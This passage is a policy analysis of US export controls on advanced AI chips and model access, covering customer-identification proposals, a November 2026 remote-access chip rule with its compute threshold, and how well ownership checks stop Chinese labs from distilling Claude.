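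The episode is good evidence that labs and clouds can withdraw a model from everybody within hours but can't yet exclude people by nationality. A government that orders such an exclusion should expect to interrupt its own citizens' work too.

### The 2024 proposal on customer identification

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to collect some of the missing information. American firms that rent out raw computing power would have had to verify the identities of their foreign customers and those customers' ultimate owners, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

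The proposal would have given clouds much of what they need for an ownership test. It might not have covered resold models, since a customer who only asks Claude questions isn't renting a machine in the usual sense. Cloud companies would have had to pay to check many harmless customers, and some foreign customers might have moved to providers outside the US with looser checks.

The reporting duty lost its basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The identity checks were based on an earlier order that Trump signed in 2021, so they could have gone ahead separately, but the Commerce Department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule on them.

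Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a cloud company could be liable for helping a customer export a model unlawfully. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explained that the government expected cloud companies to ask whether a customer planned to take a trained model abroad, and to apply for a licence if necessary. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and has now formally repealed it.

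### The November 2026 rule on chips

Since November 2023, the government has required exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is located, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a Chinese lab could rent the same chips in a data centre in another country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, extended the licence requirement to that arrangement in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in any country under a US arms embargo, including China, or to those companies' subsidiaries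 elsewhere. A data centre that starts serving these customers after buying the chips also needs a licence.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", at one data centre or across linked ones. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on a close relative of the H100. That would take 760 chips about five months.

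Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must now investigate their customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly. Anthropic wants resellers to apply a similar test, so a cloud company that builds a system to comply with the chip rule could also use it to check Claude customers. The system might still not cover most Claude users, because the chip rule gives a cloud company no reason to investigate the owners of a studio that spends a few hundred dollars a month.

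The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media posts or products in an online shop. The exemption makes sense as policy, but the same chips can also train language models. A data centre would have to monitor the work closely enough to tell the two apart, or trust the customer's description.

The government also added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with a US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which suggests close White House interest.

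### Access to a model and access to chips

The rule doesn't prohibit a Chinese company from using Claude, so a company that loses access to chips can still pay to use a model that someone else runs. Anthropic's ownership rule doesn't stop a company that loses access to Claude from renting chips and training a competing model on them.

| | Controlling access to a model | Controlling access to chips |
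|---|---|---|
| What the customer wants | Answers from a finished model | Machines for training or running any model |
| How much is useful | A single request can be enough | Usually hundreds of chips for weeks or months, for training |
| Who sets the rule | Mostly the lab | The US government |
| Who has to check | The lab, the cloud or a reseller | The chip exporter and the data centre |
| What a user who gets through can keep | The answers | The trained model |

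Anthropic argues that limits on chips make stolen access less useful, because distilling at scale takes advanced chips to train on the collected answers. Stolen access can also weaken limits on chips, since good answers from Claude can save a lab some of the computing it would otherwise need. But the chip threshold alone wouldn't reveal a distillation campaign. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude, spread over several months and many accounts, probably occupied far fewer than 760 of the chips on which Claude runs.

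The government ended its export control on model weights when it repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, and its standing controls now focus on chips. It can still restrict a particular model by private letter, as it did in June, and cloud companies can't prepare well for that.

### Do the checks work?

Chinese labs kept using Claude after Anthropic barred their country, and the US agencies say they continued after it barred their subsidiaries. Better identity checks might have stopped some of the 24,000 accounts, but they would have done little about networks that could replace accounts quickly, and nothing about stolen accounts.

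This evidence is biased, though, because investigators report the campaigns that continued and can't count the companies that gave up. Anthropic expected its ownership rule to reduce its revenue, presumably because many Chinese-owned firms would obey it. A multinational with lawyers and a reputation to protect is unlikely to buy access from a grey-market proxy. The checks therefore seem to work mainly on the firms that pose the least danger, law-abiding ones such as the game studio. They may also make distillation slower and more expensive for firms that evade them, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

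Checks on chips should work better because a lab can't spread a large training run over thousands of small accounts without anyone noticing, but they depend on honest answers about ownership from data centres that US officials can't easily inspect. In January 2026 the US government even allowed some chip exports to China on condition that the Chinese recipient screens its own customers and prevents unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). A recipient that wants to keep its customers has a reason not to screen them closely.

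The November rule is too new to have produced results. Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence by about 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future chip purchases. Their applications could give the government its first reasonably complete list of who rents American chips to Chinese labs, though it would leave out data centres that don't apply.
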